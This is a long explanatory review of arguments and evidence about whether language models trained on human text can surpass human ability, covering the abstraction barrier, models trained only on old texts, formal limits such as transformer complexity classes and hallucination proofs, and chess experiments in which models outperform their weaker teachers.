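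There is good evidence that training produces specialists' knowledge in language models as well as rewarding it. Language models already answer questions about fish like a fish expert and questions about Ukraine like a Ukrainian, and few people could do both. In 2023 there was less evidence that training also produces the ability to make new inferences. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wrote fairly good Catalan although Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text, so it could probably tell Catalan speakers things that none of them knew. But Cunningham could not find a clear question that a language model answers correctly and no human can. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 provide such questions, but they come from systems built with much more than pretraining, so they don't establish what imitation alone can do.

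### The abstraction barrier

A model could combine everything people have written and still be limited to the concepts they used. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier and credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Over thousands of years, people extracted ideas such as force and causality from an unlabeled world, whereas models receive those ideas ready-made. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because this requires an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality. If he is right, the rapid rise in test scores may reflect mastery of existing human knowledge and be a poor guide to progress beyond it.

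They illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on the usual quantity of text, but only on science from before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

A model trained only on pre-Newtonian texts would very likely not arrive at general relativity, but neither would a scholar who had only those texts. People took more than two centuries after Newton's *Principia* to reach it, and they needed new instruments and many intermediate theories. A fairer test would be to give a model what a discoverer knew and see whether it can take the next step.

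In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, examines how Einstein arrived at general relativity. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction draws conclusions from premises, induction generalises from many observations, and abduction proposes a new explanation. He grants that a language model could plausibly do the deduction if given Einstein's premises, but considers it structurally incapable of coming up with them. Einstein had too little data for induction. According to the summary in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), Newtonian physics faced no decisive empirical crisis, and Einstein got his starting point by imagining an observer in a falling lift. Zahavy attributes this thought experiment to a bodily sense of the physical world that text models lack, and suggests giving AI systems "world models", which learn to simulate physical surroundings.

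The history suggests that finding patterns in data was not enough. It is weaker evidence that a model needs a body, because the lift thought experiment takes only a few sentences to state and human writing contains many descriptions of falling. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still debated, because systems such as Google's Co-Scientist have proposed hypotheses and laboratories have confirmed some of their predictions.

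### Models that have read only old texts

Researchers have begun trying the fairer test. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. According to Zhang, Hla described to it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, as well as Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it didn't develop the idea, and it failed in most cases, often imitating the language of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

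Even the near miss may have depended on human help. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model card for one of Hla's versions, describes reinforcement learning on this kind of conflict between observations and nineteenth-century physics. Someone who picks the photoelectric effect from everything unexplained in 1900 has also done part of the discoverer's work.

A larger model, talkie, learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether models of this kind could write programs in Python, a modern programming language, after seeing a few examples in the prompt. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the function that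 decodes it by changing a plus to a minus. This success is modest but hard to attribute to memory. Performance on the task improves slowly but steadily with model size.

A failure by such a model is hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues found that models learn only 30% as efficiently from conventionally scanned old text as from human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Even their planned next model was to be only roughly as capable as GPT-3, so talkie's failures are weak evidence of what a leading model of 2026 could do with the same texts.

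Successes are also suspect, because later knowledge leaks into the training data through misdated books and modern footnotes. For example, talkie can give details of the Second World War and the United Nations despite its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, measuring how improbable each event's description is under the model and whether the model can recall the event. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to pretend it lives in 1911 does not reliably remove later knowledge, so this is no substitute for training only on old text.

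Researchers can instead disguise a historical case by replacing the names in it. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model with 20 billion weights had to identify which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's relativity did and Lorentz's ether theory did not. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with the replacements, while guessing would give 50%. The model seems to have recalled the history rather than judged the theories, although the test used only five cases and one fairly small model.

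*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws to discover, which the systems could not have memorized. If systems succeed there but make no comparable advance in real physics, the reason may be that the remaining theories are too complex or too hard to test.

### Learning on the job

A language model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, whereas a new employee usually makes fewer mistakes by the tenth week than in the first. Developers could keep updating the weights, but neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, the ability to keep gaining competence without this loss, among the clear practical limitations of today's models. The objection is especially serious for anyone who, like Goldfeder and colleagues, defines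 the goal as a system that can learn whatever people need it to do.

One reply is that a system can learn without changing its model's weights. Its software can save notes, programs and solved problems, then put the relevant ones into the model's input when a similar task comes up. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, since in recent history people became more capable largely by accumulating books and tools, while their genes hardly changed. Developers can also train the next model on the current model's best work. On this view, the whole process of building models continues to learn with each new model.

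But Cunningham's idea of tacit knowledge helps explain why notes can fall short. An editor who has worked with the same novelist for five years may know at once that a chapter doesn't work, yet be unable to write down the rule. A model might learn the editor's judgement from a long enough record of past decisions, but Genewein and colleagues also list very long inputs as a limitation. The objection is therefore strongest for jobs that depend on years of experience in one place.

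### Text in place of experience

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, have criticised language models' reliance on text. A language model learns what people have written about the world, whereas people and animals also learn by acting and seeing what happens.

Genewein and colleagues mention a technical version of the problem, in which records of other people's decisions don't contain enough information to learn how to make such decisions. Suppose a doctor notices a rash, leaves it out of the notes and prescribes a drug. In the notes, patients given that drug usually have a certain disease. A model trained on the notes then takes the doctor's place and prescribes the drug without having seen any rash. It may then treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient has the disease, an error researchers call self-delusion.

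Small errors can also compound. As Cunningham explains, a system that only imitates experts has no examples of what to do in situations experts never get into. One mistake can put it in such a situation, where it is more likely to make another.

The natural reply is to let models act and learn from the results, as reinforcement learning already does. Genewein and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learned from a very large number of computer-generated tasks. They report that problems such as self-delusion have eased to some degree with newer models, but they don't rule out that some will prove fundamental. The objection is therefore much stronger against a base model than against one that has spent months attempting tasks. It remains strong where real experience is slow or expensive to collect, because models must then learn from simulations, which include only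 what their builders knew how to simulate.

Sutton's position also shows that someone can expect computation to be decisive and still think human text is the wrong thing to apply it to, so this dispute isn't about scale. His essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research is a standard argument for relying on ever more computation, and Genewein and colleagues cite it as such.

### A million fast copies

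Even if some of these objections are correct and individual systems stop improving at about the level of a capable person, they would still have advantages from running on computers. Today's models can process several books in seconds, and Genewein and colleagues expect future systems to have far larger working memories than people. Exact copies of a model can also pool what they learn from different experiences by averaging the weight changes each copy's experience would produce.

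These advantages grow with computing power, though fast communication may also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate only slowly and have to compress what they know. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data may not need such abstractions, and may never learn to form them.

Whether a million fast copies of a human-level system would be superhuman depends on the work. If 5% of a project has to be done one step after another, adding copies can make the project at most 20 times faster than it would be with one copy. Running each copy faster would shorten the thinking in that 5%. At 100 times human speed, ten years of thought takes about five weeks. But faster thinking wouldn't shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

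Copies help most when a program can check the answer. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one of a million copies finds it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

Without a checker, somebody has to recognise the one good answer among a million. The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently, but identical systems may well share a blind spot. If an average chess player misjudges a position, a million copies of that player will probably misjudge it too. The copies can do better by dividing the possible lines of play among themselves and searching them, as a chess engine does, but this depends on exact rules and a definite result.

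Human groups benefit from the variety of their members as well as their number. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical models can benefit in the same way. They observe that today's AI teams often benefit from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation.

They also suggest that a collective could become superintelligent even if the abstraction barrier limits each member. Whether it could depends on what the barrier is. If each copy can form new concepts but rarely does, a million copies would produce many more of them, which would help if someone or something could tell which were useful. If no copy can form a new concept at all, adding copies would not produce one. Such a collective would still fall short of ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it, because a large group of human experts could sometimes find the new concept that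 a problem required.

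## Mathematical results on the limits of language models

Nobody has stated the abstraction barrier hypothesis precisely enough to prove or refute it. Other claims about the limits of what machines can do come with proofs, and some of the papers have titles that sound conclusive. How much a proof settles depends on its assumptions and on whether it also applies to people.

### A score over all computable tasks

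*Universal Intelligence* (2007) presents the formal measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It grades any agent, human or machine, by the rewards the agent collects across every task that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable tasks μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward on a task, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the task, so each extra bit halves the task's weight.

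Suppose there were only three tasks, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. An agent that scores 1 on the simplest task and 0 on the others gets 0.125 in total. An agent that scores 0.5 on the simplest and 1 on the other two gets about 0.095, so it ranks lower despite being better at two of the three tasks.

Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible weighted average score across environments. It predicts by Solomonoff induction, then picks the action with the best expected long-run reward across all the environments that fit its observations so far. It explores only when the information seems likely to increase its later reward. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI isn't the best agent for every task, so a specialised system may beat it on a particular benchmark.

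The theorem allows for performance well above human level. For example, a program of a few hundred bits can produce a stream of digits that looks random to everyone, yet AIXI would make at most roughly as many mistakes in predicting the stream as the program has bits. But no computer can run AIXI, just as none can run Solomonoff induction, and the theorem doesn't show how close a language model could come. The theorem applies equally to people and machines, provided that a computer could in principle simulate whatever people do. Most researchers accept that condition, though the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can simulate.

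The measure is also a poor practical test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a program can only approach the true score in the limit. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simple tasks more weight. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length. In the example above, a language that could express the second task in 2 bits would give it a weight of 1/4 and reverse the ranking.

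No one knows whether a fast version of universal prediction exists. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima construct an algorithm that extrapolates sequences generated by any unknown process that runs in limited time. The algorithm is efficient only if computers can quickly find the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit. Computers that could do this could also break most modern encryption. If encryption is secure, there are sequences that no fast learner, including a person, can predict in practice.

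### One pass and many

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has a fixed number of layers. A longer input adds parallel computation but does not add layers.

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and the task is to name their final order after a long list of swaps. Swapping the first and third cups turns ABCDE into CBADE. Swapping the third and fifth then gives CBEDA, and swapping the first two gives BCEDA.

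A shortcut is to combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combine pairs of those rearrangements, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds of combining, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, though slowly, while the number of layers stays the same.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve if their gates can take majority votes. Tracking five cups through a list of swaps is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as complexity theorists generally conjecture, no transformer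 can track the cups in a single pass for lists of every length.

The theorem rules out only a model that succeeds on lists of every length. If each round of combining took two layers, forty layers would be enough for a million swaps. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that a model could handle any list a person is likely to write, although training may fail to find the shortcut.

The difficulty goes away if the model writes down the new order after each swap and reads it back before applying the next one. Merrill and Sabharwal prove how much a model gains from writing different numbers of intermediate steps. A polynomial number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, *n*.

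| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, with no known concrete example |
| About *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking the cups |
| About *n*² | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

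The positive results use a slightly modified architecture and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would probably take too much computation to be practical.

Later work has not changed this picture. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, while transformers with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports a related result by Li and colleagues that written steps let a model with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more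 layers. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles, was refuted in October 2026, but this doesn't affect the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

People have much the same limitation. Almost anyone could use a pencil to work out the final order after a thousand swaps, but hardly anyone could see it at a glance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show the same contrast in real models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled out the word and correctly found one. Part of the difficulty is that the models receive the word as tokens rather than letters.

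### Unavoidable false answers

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that no computable model can avoid them on every possible problem. They count any difference between a model's answer and the correct one as a hallucination.

The proof uses a method called diagonalisation. It puts the models in one list and all possible questions in another. It then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. The list includes each model at every stage of training, so more data doesn't help. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models up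 to that point in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

This proof needs no unproven assumption about hard problems, but it constructs the "correct answers" from the models' own answers so that the models will fail. If a person's answers are computable, the same construction works on that person, or on everyone alive, so it doesn't show a difference between machines and people.

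Xu and colleagues also list more natural problems. No model that runs in polynomial time can list every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet, because there are 2^n of them. At *n* = 100 that is more than 10^30 strings, which no human could write down either. For other problems, such as deciding whether some of a set of numbers add up to a target, they assume P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers can't find solutions in polynomial time to some problems whose solutions they can check in polynomial time. The conjecture is still open, and the October refutation doesn't contradict it, because the new algorithms are faster than expected but don't run in polynomial time.

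A model can also be wrong infinitely often and still be wrong very rarely. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but only ten among the first billion whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this reply in its title. A model's unavoidable errors could all be on questions that nobody will ever ask.

A model can also avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't very useful. Xu and colleagues make a similar exception for a model that never answers, and say their main theorem doesn't cover systems that get extra information from tools or databases.

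What Kalai and colleagues prove concerns base models, and it holds even if every training document is correct. They compare producing an answer with the easier-looking task of judging whether an answer is valid. In simplified form,

error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

The misjudgement rate is the share of answers the model would misclassify, in an even mix of valid and wrong ones, if its own probabilities were used to classify them. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often things occur in the training text. If a model has never seen a certain person's birthday, it can do no better than chance at telling valid answers from wrong ones, so its misjudgement rate is 0.5. There are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. With δ = 0, the error rate is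 at least 1 − 2/364, or about 99%.

A simpler rule follows for arbitrary facts like birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by always declining to answer, but then it would no longer match the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise rescaling some of the model's probabilities would reduce the average penalty. Matching the text therefore naturally leads to errors.

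Further training can make a model less well calibrated, as happened with GPT-4 after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing then scores better on average than declining, since even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. They suggest penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, answering with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should decline. With 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.5, so it should answer.

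These results don't guarantee people an advantage over language models. Someone who had read the same documents would also have to guess or admit not knowing. A superhuman system could still make mistakes, but they would need to be fewer or less serious than people's.

Some versions of the theory define hallucination without reference to truth. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training documents could have produced it. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia. Even a correct proof of a new theorem would be a hallucination, so an inevitability result in this framework can't show that models are unable to discover things.

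### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most direct claim of impossibility in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Dr. Ingenia samples situations and what people do in them, and looks for a program of limited size that behaves roughly like a human.

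The required standard is very low. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are appropriate in a situation, random choice succeeds 5% of the time. The program has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex, and the learning method only has to find such a program some of the time. van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no method can meet this standard in polynomial time. They infer that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", far from human behaviour despite appearances.

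1. Take a collection of strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss.
2. Deciding which of these is the case is intractable, by an earlier theorem.
3. Suppose that a fast method for learning human behaviour exists. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
4. Test the resulting program on new strings. If it beats chance, a perfect program exists, and otherwise none does.
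5. This would quickly solve the intractable problem, so the fast learning method can't exist.

Hirahara proved the earlier theorem in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), assuming that even algorithms that make random choices can't solve all problems in NP in polynomial time. The October refutation doesn't disprove this assumption either. Van Rooij and colleagues go further and infer that learning human behaviour would take "astronomical" resources. But their assumption rules out only polynomial time, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was the usual reason to expect problems like this to take close to exponential time.

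Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in step 3. The proof assumes a method that learns human behaviour, but then gives it arbitrary strings. The method could fail on those strings and still learn human behaviour. The proof shows that every fast learning method fails on some data, which computer scientists have long known. To support its conclusion, it would have to show that every fast method fails on data about human behaviour.

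Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so learning to classify ImageNet images should also be intractable, yet neural networks do it well. The same argument would imply that even learning to sort images into bright and dark ones is intractable.

Real data has structure that a learner can exploit, such as the rules that human chess moves follow. How much a learner benefits depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern it finds easily. Suppose a rule counts the 1s in three hidden positions of a long string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the total is odd. On random strings, a guess with two of the three positions right predicts no better than a coin toss, so a method that improves by small steps gets no signal that it is close. A method that solves linear equations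 finds the positions from slightly more examples than the string has positions. *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, a blog post about this type of rule, notes that such difficulties are separate from whether P equals NP.

A defender of the proof could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour must include data as hard to learn from as any other. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out any algorithm in their heads. With pen and paper they leave intermediate steps, which might make the learning problem easier if the data include them. If the data omit something essential, such as the secret key to a coded message, learning may be impossible, but for an uninteresting reason. Guerzhoy doesn't prove that human behaviour is learnable, but the objection succeeds against the published proof, and repairing that proof would require a mathematical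 description of human behaviour.

Even if the proof were repaired, it would address how closely a system can match human behaviour, not how capable it can be. A system could fail to match human behaviour because it was better at the task. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, doesn't play like a person and beats every human player.

Newer results on the difficulty of learning don't fill the gap. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes the link between NP-hardness and the intractability of learning as still "elusive", with known barriers to some standard kinds of proof. In *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) prove new hardness results under two assumptions, one about cryptography and one about the length of logical proofs. Both assumptions need to be checked again because they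 involve subexponential bounds, where the October algorithms made progress. In any case, these results concern the hardest data a learner could face, so Guerzhoy's objection also applies.

### What a decisive theorem would need

A proof that language models can't become superhuman in general would have to show that people can do something no such system can do, even with tools and written notes. None of these theorems shows that. The limits on computable systems apply to people too, unless Penrose is right that human thought isn't computable, and the limit on what a model can compute in a single pass no longer applies once it can write out intermediate steps.

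A proof that language models cannot do a task perfectly is also little evidence that they cannot do it better than people. Complexity theorists proved decades ago that perfect play in chess, extended to boards of any size, takes more than polynomial time, but the computer Deep Blue still beat Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Genewein and colleagues note that such limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions can do well in practice.

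*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues for impossibility on different grounds, claiming that an artificial general intelligence would require modelling systems that mathematics can't model adequately. If true, this could be a limit that applies to machines but not to people. But the argument is philosophical, and engineers have often succeeded without an adequate mathematical model. For example, neural networks learned to recognise cats before anyone had a mathematical theory of what cats look like.

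*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) offers a proof that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every system, whether it has general intelligence, and that a system can't use such a procedure to certify itself either. This doesn't prevent anyone from building a generally intelligent system. Similarly, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers can often prove that a particular program will. The paper states that it doesn't argue against progress in AI.

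A proof that language models can become superhuman would have to show that a feasible amount of training produces weights that outperform people at real work. AIXI is optimal but no computer can run it, and the results on models that write out intermediate steps prove that capable weights exist without showing how to find them. Such a proof would also need a mathematical definition of "nearly all intellectual work", and none exists. Guerzhoy points out that whether learning from examples works at all is a contingent fact about our universe. An argument that it can or can't work here therefore needs evidence about the universe.

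## Experiments with models trained on games by weaker players

One way to test the imitation ceiling is to train a model only on the work of people below a known level and measure whether it exceeds that level. Chess suits the test because huge numbers of games between rated players are public. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports this experiment and also proves when an imitator can and can't beat the people it learns from.

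### What counts as beating the teachers

Suppose a model learns from *k* teachers. Positions come up at random, a randomly chosen teacher picks the move in each, and pretraining fits the model to the resulting record. Every move earns a reward, such as the chance of winning after it, and a player's score *R* is the average reward over a set of test positions. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, the model "transcends" its teachers if

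R(model) > max R(teacher)

The definition requires the model to score higher than its best teacher. It doesn't have to beat whichever teacher is best in each position, which was Cunningham's hardest standard. The definition doesn't depend on how good the teachers are, so a model that learned from beginners could meet it and still lose to most club players.

Perfect imitation never meets this definition. The proof allows unlimited data and any function at all, so the result doesn't depend on faulty training. The model with the lowest average penalty gives each move the average of the probabilities that the teachers give it:

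f(move | position) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(move | position)

Playing from these probabilities is like having a randomly chosen teacher play each position. The model's expected score is therefore the average of the teachers' scores, which can't exceed the best teacher's score. If three teachers score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the model's expected score is 0.6.

### The likeliest move as a majority vote

Most systems have a setting called temperature, τ, that controls how strongly the program favors the moves the model rates as likelier. The program usually raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/τ, rescales the results to add up to 1, and uses them to pick a move at random. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 stay the same at a temperature of 1 and become about 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09 at 0.5. Near zero they approach 1, 0 and 0, so the program almost always picks the likeliest move.

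Zhang and colleagues prove that if always choosing the most likely move beats the best teacher on average, then sampling moves at any low enough temperature does too. The most likely move is the one with the most support among the teachers, so choosing it amounts to a majority vote.

If three players each find the right move 60% of the time in every position and scatter their mistakes over the other moves, a model that averages their play gives the right move a probability of 0.6, and no mistake can have more than 0.4. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the right move 60% of the time, as the players do, but at a temperature near zero it almost always does.

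If the players share a mistake, the low-temperature model can do worse than any of them. Suppose half of all positions contain a tempting but wrong capture, which all three players choose 60% of the time, finding the right move the other 40%. In the other half of positions, they find the right move 80% of the time. Each player is still right 60% of the time overall. But the model plays the most likely move, which is the capture in half of all positions, so it is right only 50% of the time.

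A vote among players can work even when each of them is usually wrong. If each of three players finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise plays a favourite mistake that the other two never make, the averaged probabilities are 0.4 for the right move and 0.2 for each mistake, so the most likely move is always the right one.

Another proof covers specialists who each play perfectly in one kind of position and guess at random in all others. With ten specialists and 20 legal moves, the right move gets a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/20 = 0.145, and every other move gets 0.045. Nine of the ten specialists are guessing in any given position, but the most likely move is always right because their guesses are spread evenly across the legal moves.

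### Three models with capped teachers

Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website. They trained transformers with 50 million weights on the games between players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the text of a game record one character at a time. The researchers didn't give them a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

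The models then played Stockfish at three reduced strengths, with ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140 on Lichess. Each model played 100 games at each strength, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The ratings use Glicko-2, a system similar to Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither exceeded its cap, as the proof about perfect imitation predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

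The gain came mostly from a few positions. In 100 games by the model with the 1000 cap, the researchers compared each move with 100 random draws from the same model at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. That fits how weak players lose, which is by playing reasonably for a while and then blundering. The vote removes the mistake if other players would have blundered differently or not at all.

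The same effect had already appeared in Maia, a family of chess programs that predict human moves. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, reports that each version plays above the level of the people it learned from. It compares playing the version trained on games by 1100-rated players to facing a committee of them.

Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. This is weaker evidence because the comparison is with the same models at higher temperatures, not with the people who wrote their training text.

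### Why the strongest teachers gave no gain

Zhang and colleagues suggest that players rated up to 1500 are not diverse enough. They write that a 1000-rated player may be like "a noisy 1500 rated player", but that a 1500-rated player isn't a noisy 2000-rated one. A 1000-rated player often knows the right idea but slips, and a vote can remove slips. A 1500-rated player's remaining mistakes come from lacking ideas that most players at that level also lack, so a vote among them can't supply those ideas.

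To check this, they used entropy to measure how much players disagree about the move in a given position. Entropy is highest when all moves are equally common and zero when everyone plays the same one. As they expected, disagreement was greatest in the data with the 1000 cap and least in the data with the 1500 cap. But they could measure it only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. Better players also agree more because more of them find the right move, so the measure doesn't separate shared mistakes from shared knowledge.

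Another possible explanation for the three results is that the models' size and training kept them all near 1500, regardless of how strong the players they learned from were. *Tracking vs. Deciding* (Li and Jiang, 2026) mentions an earlier 50-million-parameter model trained on game records that also played at about 1500, and *Transcendence* built on that model's code. Retraining a much larger model on the data capped at 1500 would help distinguish the two explanations.

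Besides any benefit from voting, weak players' games can help a model work out where the pieces are, which it has to do if it sees only the list of moves. Li and Jiang trained one small model on games from players of every level and another mostly on games by strong players.

| Measure | All levels | Strong players |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves | 1.06% | 1.82% |
| Human move predicted, opening | 50.0% | 53.8% |
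| Human move predicted, middlegame | 43.5% | 39.9% |
| Human move predicted, endgame | 46.8% | 40.4% |

A model trained only on strong players' games lost a 100-game match to one whose training data included weaker players' games. Weak players get into odd positions that strong players avoid, and these positions seem to teach a model to keep track of the board. The best approach was to keep all the games but give the strongest players' games up to 20 times the weight. Developers therefore can't assume that removing the worst writers' text from the training data will improve a language model's answers.

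### Other ways past the teachers

The proof that perfect imitation can't beat the best teacher assumes that every teacher is equally likely to answer any given question. But as Cunningham argued, people tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 70%. If the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text and the doctor 90% of the medical text, a perfect imitator sampled at the ordinary temperature of 1 is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time in both subjects, compared with 70% overall for each teacher.

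*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection and separates it from skill denoising, the removal of scattered errors. The researchers tested both on a network of invented facts about fictional people and places, so that a model couldn't know the answers from pretraining. They had simulated experts write paragraphs containing both true and false facts, then trained the language model GPT-2 on them.

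In the denoising test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In the selection test, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, mostly within certain topics. With enough experts, the model became almost perfect if they wrote mainly about the topics they knew. Both gains are far larger than the gain in chess, but the researchers built the experts' independence and specialisation into the data, whereas real writers copy one another's mistakes.

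Skill generalization is harder because no expert knows the answer. For example, the question might be where a company's head was born, when one expert knows who runs the company and another knows where that person was born. Cunningham's example of Ann and Ben has the same structure. A model with a billion weights learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of such questions correctly, compared with the 20% that shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer would have scored. Rewording the training paragraphs raised the result to 37%.

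Letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised accuracy above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem into skill selection, since each half of the answer is known by at least one expert. The experiment supports the view that a model can combine what separate people know, though much less reliably than it can repeat what they know. It doesn't test whether a model can acquire a skill that none of its teachers has, which Abreu and colleagues call "skill discovery" and say their framework leaves out.

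A model can also learn from its own answers if there is a reliable way to combine them. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes small transformers trained to find routes through small grids. The researchers connected several of these grids with corridors, joined the model's routes into one long route, and trained the model on that. Repeating this let the model solve larger grids than it could reliably solve at the start, and the same approach worked on two other tasks. Models that started out weaker gained less. The researchers supplied the rule for joining routes, and most kinds of expertise have no such rule.

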